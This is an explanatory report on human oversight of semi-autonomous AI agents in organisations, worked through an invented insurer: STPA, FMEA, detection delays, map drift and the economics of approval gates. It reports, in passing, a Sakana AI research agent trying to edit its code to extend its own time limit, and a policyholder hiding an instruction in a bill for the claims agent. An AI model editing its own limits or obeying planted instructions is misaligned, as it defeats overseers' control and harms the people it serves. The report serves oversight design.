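# Human oversight of semi-autonomous AI in organisations: mapping, ownership, reviewer training and failures that go unnoticed

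## What semi-autonomous AI is and what overseeing it involves

A semi-autonomous AI system carries out some actions without human approval and leaves others to people. A bank might let one answer routine letters but keep loan decisions for its staff. A software company might let one rewrite code overnight and have engineers choose in the morning which changes to keep. Human oversight means setting the system's limits, approving some of its actions, watching others as they happen and checking a portion of the rest afterwards. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of work in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories for decades before it reached ordinary offices. Oversight matters more widely now because AI takes actions where it used to produce only text or scores, and because laws such as the EU's AI Act require people to oversee the riskier uses.

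### From a goal to an action

Many of these systems are agents, meaning AI systems that receive a goal, plan steps and act through software tools. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into operations, such as a database search, an email or a payment. Someone first supplies a goal, standing instructions and a set of tools. The model then writes a plan, or perhaps only a first step. The software runs that step and returns the result to the model as more text, which the model uses to write the next step. This loop continues until the goal appears to be met, a limit stops it, or the agent reaches a point where a person has to answer.

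Suppose an insurer has an AI agent that handles 2,000 household claims every working day. A policyholder reports a burst pipe and uploads some photographs and a plumber's bill. The agent looks up the policy, checks that it covers escape of water, compares the bill with a list of usual prices, sets the payment at £640 and orders it. Nobody wrote out these steps beforehand, and a different claim would lead to different ones. An insurer would want an agent for this flexibility, but it also makes the work hard to check, because if the agent opened last year's policy by mistake, the payment would still look like any other.

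The invented insurer's agent settles 1,600 of the day's claims itself, all under £1,000, and sends the other 400 to reviewers. A reviewer is a person who checks the AI's proposed or completed actions and can change them. An override is a decision to change or reject what the AI did or proposed. On paper, a person checks all 400 claims. Each check takes 6 minutes, so this would take 40 hours a day, but the reviewers have only 6 hours a day between them, enough for 60 claims.

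### Between advice and full automation

A tool that only advises changes nothing until a person acts on it. If the invented insurer had bought one, the software would suggest £640 and a claims handler would make the payment. Full automation is the other extreme. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of the electronics that run a car's fuel injection. These work too fast for anyone to supervise, but they don't need supervision because engineers can specify in advance everything the system may do. The claims agent also acts without a person, but nobody could list in advance every claim it will receive. The people who oversee it are therefore responsible for actions they did not take and mostly did not see.

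People and AI can also divide the work within a single task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

Google has published an example with an even sharper division. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe setting the company's new model to find and fix slow spots in a software toolkit and letting it run unattended for 11 hours. They wrote its prompts and rule files beforehand. Afterwards, people reviewed the proposed changes and decided what reached users, shipping two changes and rejecting four. The run cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions, though the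 post is an advertisement for the model. Code also suits this treatment unusually well because a proposed change can wait a week for review without much harm, whereas a family with a flooded kitchen needs a quicker response.

AI companies have probably gone as far as anyone in handing work to semi-autonomous AI, and two of them have measured how far. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures, including how much AI research and development AI performs. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, under human supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure depends on what they classified as leading.

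Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead measured how many of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure was about 88%, even though AI wrote most of the production code, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components were becoming automated with people still involved. By the end of November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

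The 26% and 88% figures don't show that one company is more automated than the other, because Anthropic's figure is about who leads a piece of work and Google's is about whether a person had any necessary part in a code change. Google's figure presumably counts a change that an engineer steered for one minute the same as one that took all day.

An older figure from inside Anthropic shows how hard such counts are to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An organisation that recorded only interventions couldn't tell whether the agent needed less help or people had stopped looking. Anthropic also found that success on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it more likely that the agent needed less help.

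### What counts as oversight

The most usable definition so far comes from a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers who met in the summer of 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Software may support them, and the work is often spread across several people and departments. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

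Oversight must be "deliberate", so chance discoveries don't count. If a clerk at the invented insurer happens to notice a strange payment, that helps the company, but the company has no oversight until it gives somebody the job of looking for such payments, with the training and authority to do it. The word "sufficiently" allows for some remaining risk. Because oversight is judged by harm, the number of completed reviews isn't evidence that it works.

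Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would separately, which requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone. The second requirement matters because reviewers can make false overrides, replacing a correct AI decision with a wrong one, and a nervous reviewer can make many of them.

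*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists what a human overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can easily make someone responsible for oversight without giving them that power, and Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of human control. The invented insurer is already close to this, because its reviewer team would have 54 seconds per claim if it tried to review all 400 in its 6 hours.

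The framework's main structural idea is to separate a task from its oversight. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, any people who work with it and the organisation's rules for the job. The oversight layer contains the job of watching and correcting all this, with its own people, tools and rules. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the split with an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologists who use it to reach a diagnosis are in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer, as is a safety officer who watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. One person may hold roles in both layers. For example, a radiologist who corrects the tool on one patient's scan and then reports that it keeps missing the same kind of bleed has done oversight while doing the task.

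The oversight layer can fail while the AI system itself works correctly. For example, a dashboard can show yesterday's data, or two reviewers can each assume that the other has checked. Gaube and colleagues therefore provide a template for documenting both the AI system and the oversight layer.

They also divide the oversight layer itself, according to what people look at and what they are able to change:

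- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. People halt, modify or override them before harm occurs, as a reviewer at the invented insurer does by raising a settlement that is too low.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. People retrain or redesign the AI, or change the task and the organisation around it. At the invented insurer, an analyst might notice that payments for water damage have been shrinking for six weeks, and have the agent's instructions corrected.
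- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the hospital, a compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the developers retrain the model; at the invented insurer, the raw material would be policyholders' complaints.

Careful reviewers cannot make up for a missing systemic layer. If the invented agent began to underpay water damage claims by 5%, it would settle the £640 claim at £608, and a reviewer would see nothing odd because the fault would show only across many claims. The same is true of discrimination between groups of customers, which Gaube and colleagues give as an example of something to monitor across many decisions.

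In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and monitor the effects, then repeat the cycle. The layers also need to pass problems to one another, since a reviewer who finds the same error for the tenth time usually can't remove its cause and must hand it to somebody who can. Gaube and colleagues' paper is mostly about real-time oversight, which they accept may be infeasible where several AI systems interact.

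### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood would call much of this "control" rather than oversight. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight, in their usage, happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision". Under these definitions, the invented insurer's £1,000 limit is control, and so is a reviewer who must agree before the agent pays. A monthly check of settled claims is oversight. Gaube and colleagues would call both the reviewer and the monthly checker overseers.

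The boundary between oversight and control depends on how the system is defined, as Manheim and Homewood point out. For example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line may reject faulty products. Managers can describe the same arrangement either as a machine with separate human oversight of its output, or as one system that includes a person who controls what leaves the building. Manheim and Homewood ask only that management state plainly what the inspection is for and how it achieves that.

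Regulators and standard-setters often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and the broad sense of "oversight" will probably persist. The narrower scheme is still useful because detection alone prevents nothing. An alarm about an anomaly is useless unless the person it alerts has some means of intervening, such as stopping the agent. Manheim and Homewood are equally critical of control that exists for show. They describe workers whose job is to approve what a computer has already determined, in systems that were not built to respect their judgment, and they consider this only a veneer of human oversight.

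### Before, during and after an action

Manheim and Homewood sort interventions by whether they come before, during or after a system's deployment. For an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, it is more useful to sort them by whether they come before, during or after each action.

Before an AI acts, people can set general limits on which tools it may use, how much it may spend and which customers it may write to. These limits work however fast the AI acts and take up no reviewer time, but somebody has to foresee the case, and circumstances may change afterwards. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take the wheel in heavy rain. The safeguard works until the owner starts using the car to transport children. People can also add an approval gate, where the AI must wait until a person agrees to an action. A gate lets a person judge each case,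 including cases nobody foresaw, but it takes time the organisation may not have.

While the AI acts, a person can watch and step in. This works only if the person understands what is happening and can act before the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood doubt that such oversight is meaningful when AI changes the code of complex software, because often even the developers do not understand what a change will affect. At the invented insurer, a single payment is complete before anyone could read the claim, but a person can watch the flow of payments. If forty payments go to the same plumber in an hour, someone should pause the agent, and that person needs the authority to do so. The owner is the named person who answers for the system's results and has authority to change or stop it.

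After an agent acts, people can review what it did and try to put right any mistakes. One method is the sample audit, a check of a random or targeted selection of the agent's actions. Another is for a human to examine an AI decision that an affected person has contested, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg includes as a form of oversight in a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise. Checking afterwards takes few resources and delays nobody, and it may be enough where people can reverse the action, as when a bank catches fraud late but still recovers the money.

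Review after the fact fails where the action is irreversible or nobody finds the error. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, in which software directs patrols to certain districts. The patrols record more crime where they go, so the records appear to confirm the prediction and hide the mistake. A delayed failure is one that persists for weeks, months or years before anyone notices or acts on it. The invented agent settles 1,600 claims a day without anyone looking at the individual case before the money is paid, so any error that gets past the general limits can only be found afterwards, if at all.

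In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with such arrangements. Designers automate most of the work and leave the operator whatever they could not automate. The operator no longer practises the job's skills every day, but must still step in and perform well in a rare crisis. Much of the day goes on monitoring, which is exhausting. Bainbridge argued that automation increases the need for training. At the invented insurer, the agent handles the 1,600 small claims, from which new staff would once have learned what an ordinary burst pipe costs, and the reviewers handle the other 400.

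## Mapping what the AI does, what it can reach and who would notice a fault

An organisation needs to know which actions its AI can take before deciding which of them need a reviewer. A map is a written record of what each AI system does, what it can reach, who depends on it and who is watching it. To make one, the organisation lists its systems, then records the actions, permissions and data of each, and finally identifies the people and signals that would reveal a fault. Mapping needs no special software, but it does need time from people who know how the work is really done.

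### Taking an inventory

An inventory lists every AI system in use, with its purpose, supplier, current version and owner. Asking each department what it uses is a start, but people may overlook an AI feature that a supplier switched on in software they already had. Purchase records and the list of accounts with access to company data will reveal more systems.

The number of AI uses an organisation has to map can grow quickly. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported 10 in August 2022 and had 126 active ones by June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A public list could have included at most 61 of the 126, because the other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication.

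In September 2026 a different group of inspectors, at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reported on how the IRS manages the risks of its AI. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The inspectors also checked the records for five uses of AI and found testing documents for only one, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Five is a small sample, and missing documents don't prove that the tests weren't done. The inspectors learned from interviews that the IRS had been checking the quality of its data, but managers had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks, so a newcomer would have struggled to repeat them. The IRS agreed to improve and gave November 2026 as the date for completing impact assessments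 of high-impact AI that it had already deployed.

The IRS's AI policy calls for central tracking, independent review of every high-impact use and continuing checks on performance. It also provides for someone senior to review, and if necessary overrule, an official's decision that a system presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. Other organisations could copy this rule, because the people who describe a system's risks often want to use it.

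### What the agent can do and what it can reach

The next step is to list the actions each system can take, preferably using plain verbs. For example, the invented insurer's agent reads policies, asks policyholders for evidence, orders payments, writes letters, closes claims and passes some claims to reviewers.

Permissions need a separate check in the settings of the agent's accounts, because an agent can often do more than its job requires. If the insurer's IT department gave the agent the same kind of account as a human claims handler, for example, the agent could change a policyholder's bank details, although nobody intended it to. The insurer can remove that permission, which usually takes less work, or add the action to the map and work out who would notice if it went wrong.

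For each data source, the map should show who maintains it, how often it changes and who outside the organisation can alter it. The insurer's staff maintain the policy database and the list of usual prices, but policyholders supply the photographs and bills. A dishonest policyholder could hide a sentence in a bill that the agent would treat as an instruction.

The last part of this step is to list everyone who relies on the output. In this case they include the payments team and the insurer's actuaries, who use this year's settlements to set next year's premiums. If the agent underpaid claims for burst pipes, burst pipes would look cheaper than they are, and the error would carry over into premiums. People further down the line may not know that an AI produced their figures, but they are sometimes best placed to notice a fault.

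A manager alone can't supply all this. Herrmann (2026) writes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules describe how an organisation should work, and that daily practice follows them only in part. Groups develop their own unwritten conventions, which solve real problems. The insurer's reviewers, for example, might have agreed to approve any bill from a plumber they know without checking it. Whoever draws the map would have to sit with them for a morning to find out.

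### Asking how each command could cause harm

A list of actions doesn't show how they could do damage. One way to find out is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to start using it on a real project.

Analysts first list losses, the outcomes the organisation wants to avoid. At the invented insurer, a policyholder might not receive money they are owed, the company might pay money it doesn't owe, or private information might reach a stranger. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as the agent working from a policy no longer in force. They restate each hazard as a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the agent may settle a claim only under the policy in force on the day of the damage.

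They then draw the controllers, which are the people or programs that give commands. Thomas's *STPA intro* (2018) describes a basic loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to update its picture of the process, then follows some rule to choose the next command based on that picture. At the insurer, the claims manager commands the agent by setting its instructions and its £1,000 limit, the agent commands the payment system, and reviewers approve or change what the agent proposes. The feedback consists of confirmations, reports and complaints.

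Drawing the loop can be useful in itself because it shows which commands lack proper feedback. Suppose the insurer's payment system confirms that it has received an order but sends nothing back when the policyholder's bank rejects the money, so the agent's records would show the claim as paid.

In the third step, analysts take every command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) gives four ways, which for the agent's command to pay would look like this:

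- **Missing.** The agent never orders payment on a valid claim, and a family can't repair its kitchen.
- **Wrongly given.** The agent orders payment under a policy that has lapsed.
- **Mistimed.** The agent pays before the fraud check comes back, or so late that the plumber has stopped work.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** A single payment has no duration, so this applies only to commands that continue. Suppose a reviewer has approved a hotel for a family whose house is flooded, and the agent pays the bill each week. It could stop before the house is dry, or carry on after the family has gone home.

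The agent has five commands, not counting reading a policy, which changes nothing. If the reviewers have three (approve, change and reject) and the claims manager has three (set the limit, change the instructions and stop the agent), there are 11 commands and, at four questions each, 44 questions to answer. Some will have several answers, because a payment can be safe for one claim and unsafe for another. The questions about people matter as much as those about the agent. For example, the command to stop the agent might not be given because the only person allowed to give it is on holiday.

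Finally, analysts trace causes around the loop to find scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. If the agent pays under a lapsed policy, the database may have returned the old record first, which is a fault in the feedback. Or the agent may have had both records but no instruction about which to prefer. A correct command can also be carried out wrongly, as when the agent orders one payment and the payment system sends two. Each cause needs a different remedy, and telling the agent to be more careful would not fix any of them.

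Researchers have recently begun to try STPA on AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published sketch of a safety argument for advanced AI and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius recommends using it to complement existing safeguards or check their coverage. His evidence comes from one scenario, so we can still only guess how much STPA would add in an insurer's claims department.

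The method takes a lot of work, which language models may reduce. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help engineers with the unsafe commands and the loss scenarios. But such tools can also go wrong. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers built an AI tool for safety analysis and then ran STPA on tools of that kind. The controllers in their drawing included the language model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call. The hazards they found included a call to the model that nobody logged, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the whole analysis. They found these by reasoning about the design, so the list doesn't show how often such hazards occur.

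### Scoring the ways that parts can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts instead of its commands. Analysts list the parts and ask how each could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and what checks are already in place. They then rank each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and detectability. A higher detectability rank means the failure is harder to detect, and a 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Traditionally, analysts multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deal with the highest numbers first.

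The listing is useful, but the multiplication is unsound. Suppose the invented insurer gives these ranks to two failures:

- The agent sends one policyholder's file to another: severity 9, frequency 2, detectability 2. The product is 36.
- The agent misspells a name in a letter: severity 2, frequency 6, detectability 3. The product is also 36.

A breach of privacy and a spelling mistake can have the same product of ranks, even though the breach is more urgent. Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks produce only 120 different products.

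The underlying problem is that ranks show only order. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, and frequency ranks can be even further from the real quantities. If 3 means one failure in 10,000 claims and 6 means one in 100, going from 3 to 6 doubles the product of the ranks while the number of failures rises a hundredfold.

The order of priorities can therefore depend on the numbers chosen for the scale. If the insurer scores duplicate payments at 4 × 7 × 3 = 84, and valid claims that the agent closes without paying at 8 × 2 × 5 = 80, duplicate payments come first. If the severity scale had used 9 instead of 8 for the second kind of harm, with all harms still in the same order, the second product would be 90 and the priorities would swap, even though nobody had learned anything new about either failure.

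It is safer to look at severity first than to multiply the ranks. The American and German car industries did roughly this in 2019, when their joint handbook replaced the product of the ranks with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. An organisation that has real figures for frequency and cost can multiply those.

FMEA suits parts that break in known and separate ways, especially where there are records of how often they do. At the insurer, these parts might be the link to the payment system, the scanner that reads bills and the overnight update of the price list. STPA is better where every part works and harm comes from how the parts interact. According to the view of accidents behind STPA, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* traces to Leveson, harm in complex software usually arises this way. For example, when the agent paid under a lapsed policy, the database returned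 a genuine record, the price was right and the money arrived. An analyst checking the parts one at a time could easily miss the fault.

A company without the resources to do both in full could use STPA for the few commands that move money or can't be undone, and FMEA for the underlying equipment.

### Who would notice, by what signal and after how long

Both methods cover detection, but in little detail. An arrow marked "feedback" on an STPA drawing may stand for a report that nobody opens. FMEA's detectability rank rates the chance of catching a failure but doesn't record who would catch it or when. For an agent that acts thousands of times a day, the delay can matter more than anything else. Time to detection, measured from the start of a failure until a person recognises it, is worth recording in its own column.

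The invented insurer's table might begin like this:

| Failure | Who would notice | By what signal | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one plumber forty times in an hour | Payments analyst on duty | Alert on payments to a single payee | Within the hour |
| The bank rejects a payment that the agent has recorded as paid | The policyholder | No money arrives | One to two weeks |
| The agent keeps paying for a hotel after the family has gone home | A reviewer | Monthly list of open hotel stays | Up to a month |
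| The agent underpays water damage by 5% | Claims analyst | Falling average in the claims figures | About six weeks |
| The agent overpays for tiles because the price list is wrong | Nobody | None | Unknown |

The last row is probably the most valuable. Policyholders who receive too little sometimes complain, but those who receive too much rarely do, so an insurer that relies on complaints will learn mostly about its underpayments. A table that never lists "nobody" is suspicious, and so is one whose second column contains "the dashboard" or "the team". A dashboard can't notice anything, and the members of a team may leave it to each other.

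An organisation can check an entry by asking the named person to show the signal. If the claims analyst has to hunt for the report, or last opened it in the spring, the correct entry is "nobody".

Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and the insurer has all three problems. The overpayment for tiles is hidden, and the fall in water damage payments takes weeks to show. The rejected payment leaves three traces that each look minor alone: the bank's message goes to the finance department, the agent's records show the claim as paid, and the complaint reaches the call centre.

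The insurer can also use the last column to work out what a delay costs. Suppose that 300 of the agent's daily claims are for water damage and that the correct payment averages £640. A 5% underpayment takes £32 from each policyholder, or £9,600 a day in total. After six weeks (30 working days), the agent has underpaid 9,000 claims by a total of £288,000. If the analyst checked the average every week and spotted the fall after five working days, the figures would be 1,500 claims and £48,000, though a 5% fall might not stand out in a single week's figures. The multiplication is valid because claims, pounds and days are real quantities, and the insurer can use the same calculation to compare any two rows for which it has estimates.

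### A template for recording the oversight as well

The map so far mostly covers the agent and the work around it. The three-part template from Gaube and colleagues records the same detail about the people who oversee the work.

The organisation first describes the task's goals, risks and measurable outcomes. It then describes the AI system, including its inputs and outputs, how much it may do without a person, and the conditions in which it is known to perform badly. Next, it sets out the skills, authority, duties and intentions of the people who work with the system or are affected by it. Finally, it describes the reporting lines and rules around them.

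In the second part, the organisation answers similar questions about the oversight, covering its purpose, the technology that supports it, the staff and how they are organised. The organisation has to record how the monitoring tools could fail and whether the overseers have the authority to halt the system. It also records how the overseers report incidents and coordinate with departments such as IT and legal.

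The third part describes the process. The organisation records which signals people monitor, how they interpret them and how often they check them. It then sets out how people assess a risk, how they decide and document their reasons, and which interventions they can make.

The organisation completes the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Each part has four headings, so a full template has 4 + 12 + 12 = 28 entries. That is a fair amount of writing for one system, so a small organisation might reasonably start with the systems that can do the most harm.

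Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The researchers also found that thorough answers required a range of people, including some who work with the AI every day and some who know the technology or its governance. These trials show that people can complete the template and learn something from it. However, the template's designers tried it themselves, and nobody has yet compared organisations that use it with similar ones that don't.

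The template has a heading for how often people monitor, but none for how long a fault could run before they recognise it. Even people who check a report every Monday could miss a fault for months if the report's figures are three months old. The insurer could therefore add the last column of its table to the monitoring entry.

### When the map no longer matches the system

A map describes the system on the day somebody drew it. It can become outdated when the supplier updates the model, a manager edits the instructions or an engineer adds a data source. Even if none of these changes is a mistake, people may keep planning their oversight from the old map.

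Suppose a storm brings the invented insurer a week of heavy claims, and the claims manager raises the agent's limit from £1,000 to £2,000 to keep up. Nobody lowers it after the storm passes, and the map still shows £1,000. If 50 claims a day fall between the two limits, the number going to reviewers drops from 400 a day to 350. The overworked reviewers welcome this drop, although it is the clearest sign of the fault.

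*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes several hazards of this kind. The tool's standing rules could change between runs, and two documents could come from different versions of the model without anyone realising. An organisation with that problem can't reliably establish what it was running last month or whether a change of version caused a fault. A simple precaution is to record the model version, instructions and limits in force for every action the agent takes.

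The consequences are worse when an update makes the AI more capable or gives it more freedom. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the rule that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch, and then either the safeguards must improve or the model's autonomy must shrink to what the existing safeguards can cover. The paper is about severe risks from advanced AI, but the rule would also work for an insurer. For example, a new model that can negotiate with plumbers by telephone shouldn't do so until somebody has decided who would notice a bad deal.

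Software can detect many of the differences between the map and the live system. The insurer could run a nightly program that compares the limits, permissions, model version and data sources in each, and reports any differences to the agent's owner. The owner then has to decide whether to update the map, because the live setting is a sensible improvement that nobody recorded, or to change the system back, as with the storm limit.

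Programs of this kind will not detect changes in what people do. The reviewers may start trusting ten plumbers instead of one, or the analyst who watched the water damage figures may move to another department while her name stays in the table. To catch these changes, someone has to ask each person on the map what they still look at, perhaps twice a year and after every reorganisation.

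## Choosing which actions wait for a person, and staffing the review

Once an organisation has its map, it can decide how people will oversee each of the AI's actions. It can set limits in advance, make the AI wait at an approval gate, have somebody watch it live, or audit a sample of actions afterwards. Most actions need a combination of these. Gates deserve the most thought because every action they cover takes a person's time, and because a gate with too few reviewers can be worse than no gate.

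### Matching the oversight to the action

Whether an action should wait for a person depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it does if it is wrong, how quickly it has to happen and how often the AI does it.

The first consideration is whether an action can be reversed. If people can easily undo it, and would learn in time that they should, a sample audit may be enough. Otherwise the organisation needs a limit or a gate. The possible harm then determines how much oversight is justified. Some actions may happen too fast for a gate or live monitoring, and the number of cases determines whether people can review all of them or only some.

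For four actions of the invented insurer's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Harm if wrong | Times a day | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a policyholder for more photographs | Yes | A small nuisance | 900 | Sample audit |
| Pay a claim of under £1,000 | Partly, because overpayments are hard to recover | Up to £1,000 | 1,600 | Spending limit, live alert on unusual payments, sample audit |
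| Pay a larger claim | Partly | Sometimes tens of thousands of pounds | 400 | Gate, at least for the claims where an error would cost most |
| Change a policyholder's bank details | Not once the money has gone | The whole payment | Rarely | Remove the permission |

The last row needs no reviewer at all once the insurer has removed the permission.

Actions that nobody can undo may be a small minority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, the model classified each action from limited context. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so an insurer should expect a higher share.

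Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company sorts the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three tiers in much the same way. The agent may read and search files freely, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can see and reverse those edits. Nearly everything else, including operating system commands and web requests, must first pass an automated check. The insurer could likewise let its agent read policies and draft letters freely, and check its work only before it sends a letter or pays money.

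### What steering, monitoring and auditing miss

Each form of oversight has blind spots, and some showed up clearly in a biology laboratory. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork there with a team that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks properly. *The Oversight Fallacy*, their report for the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into steering, which means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts; real-time monitoring, which includes approval gates; and auditing afterwards.

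An audit can miss a bad method that happens to give a good answer. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used the figures from just one fly. By chance that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The invented insurer's agent might similarly price a burst pipe correctly at £640 by copying the last claim from the same street. An auditor who checked only the amount would pass it, and the agent would misprice the next pipe.

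Auditing the steps as well can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a record of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, so an auditor would need about 10 hours to read 20 such records.

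Live monitoring can miss an error that leaves the overall picture looking normal. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked this kind of work with a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. But one of the programming languages numbered video frames from zero and another numbered them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the graph still looks plausible. If the insurer's agent made the same mistake in a list of payments, each policyholder would receive the next one's payment, but an analyst watching the flow would see the correct total and average.

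The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, and the researcher devised the graph to spot trouble early. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of monitor, which shows a few signs that someone can act on and leaves out most of the detail. The one-frame error shows that somebody has to choose those signs with particular failures in mind.

Steering an agent depends on how much people can specify beforehand. The team argued about whether to give agents a short prompt with just the goal and the data, which left them to invent their own method, or a long one that also set out intermediate steps and file conventions. Whoever wrote the long prompt had to work out much of the method themselves, and few scientists would want to do that for every task. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one.

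Limits also have to be set where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh retell a case from the company Sakana AI, whose research agent had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The insurer should therefore enforce its £1,000 limit in the payment system, because the agent might not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions.

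This evidence comes from one laboratory and a handful of cases, so we can't tell from it how often each kind of oversight fails. But the cases do show why an organisation shouldn't rely on only one kind. An audit of the method would have caught the copied £640, and a limit in the payment system would have still applied no matter what the agent did to its own code.

### When a gate pays for itself

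A gate prevents some errors, introduces others and costs money. A short formula combines the three.

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and each wrong decision does harm *H*, in pounds. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, is *d*. If reviewers correct every error they notice, review prevents harm worth *p* × *d* × *H* per case on average. But reviewers also make false overrides. The AI is right in a share 1 − *p* of cases, and if reviewers wrongly change a share *f* of those, they cause harm worth (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*. If each review costs *c*, the gate pays when

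*pdH* − (1 − *p*)*fH* > *c*

Suppose the invented insurer's agent is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 0.2% of correct decisions, and each review costs £4. In 1,000 claims the agent makes 10 errors. Reviewers correct 6 of them but wrongly override about 2 of the 990 correct decisions. Review therefore costs £4,000 and leaves about 4 fewer wrong decisions, so it is worth the money only if a wrong decision does more than about £1,000 of harm.

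That break-even figure is very sensitive to the reviewers' performance:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | £995 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.2% | £3,922 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.2% | £142 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | Never |

In the last row, the reviewers still correct 6 errors in 1,000 claims but spoil about 20 correct decisions. Review then does net harm at any level of stakes, and the harm grows as the stakes rise. With these error and catch rates, the gate stops being useful once reviewers wrongly override more than about 6 in every 1,000 correct decisions. The harm is easy to overlook because every override looks like a reviewer doing the job.

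The third row shows the value of choosing which claims to review. If the insurer can identify a group of claims that the agent gets wrong 5% of the time, perhaps those with handwritten bills or two policies at one address, reviewing that group saves money even when an error costs only £142.

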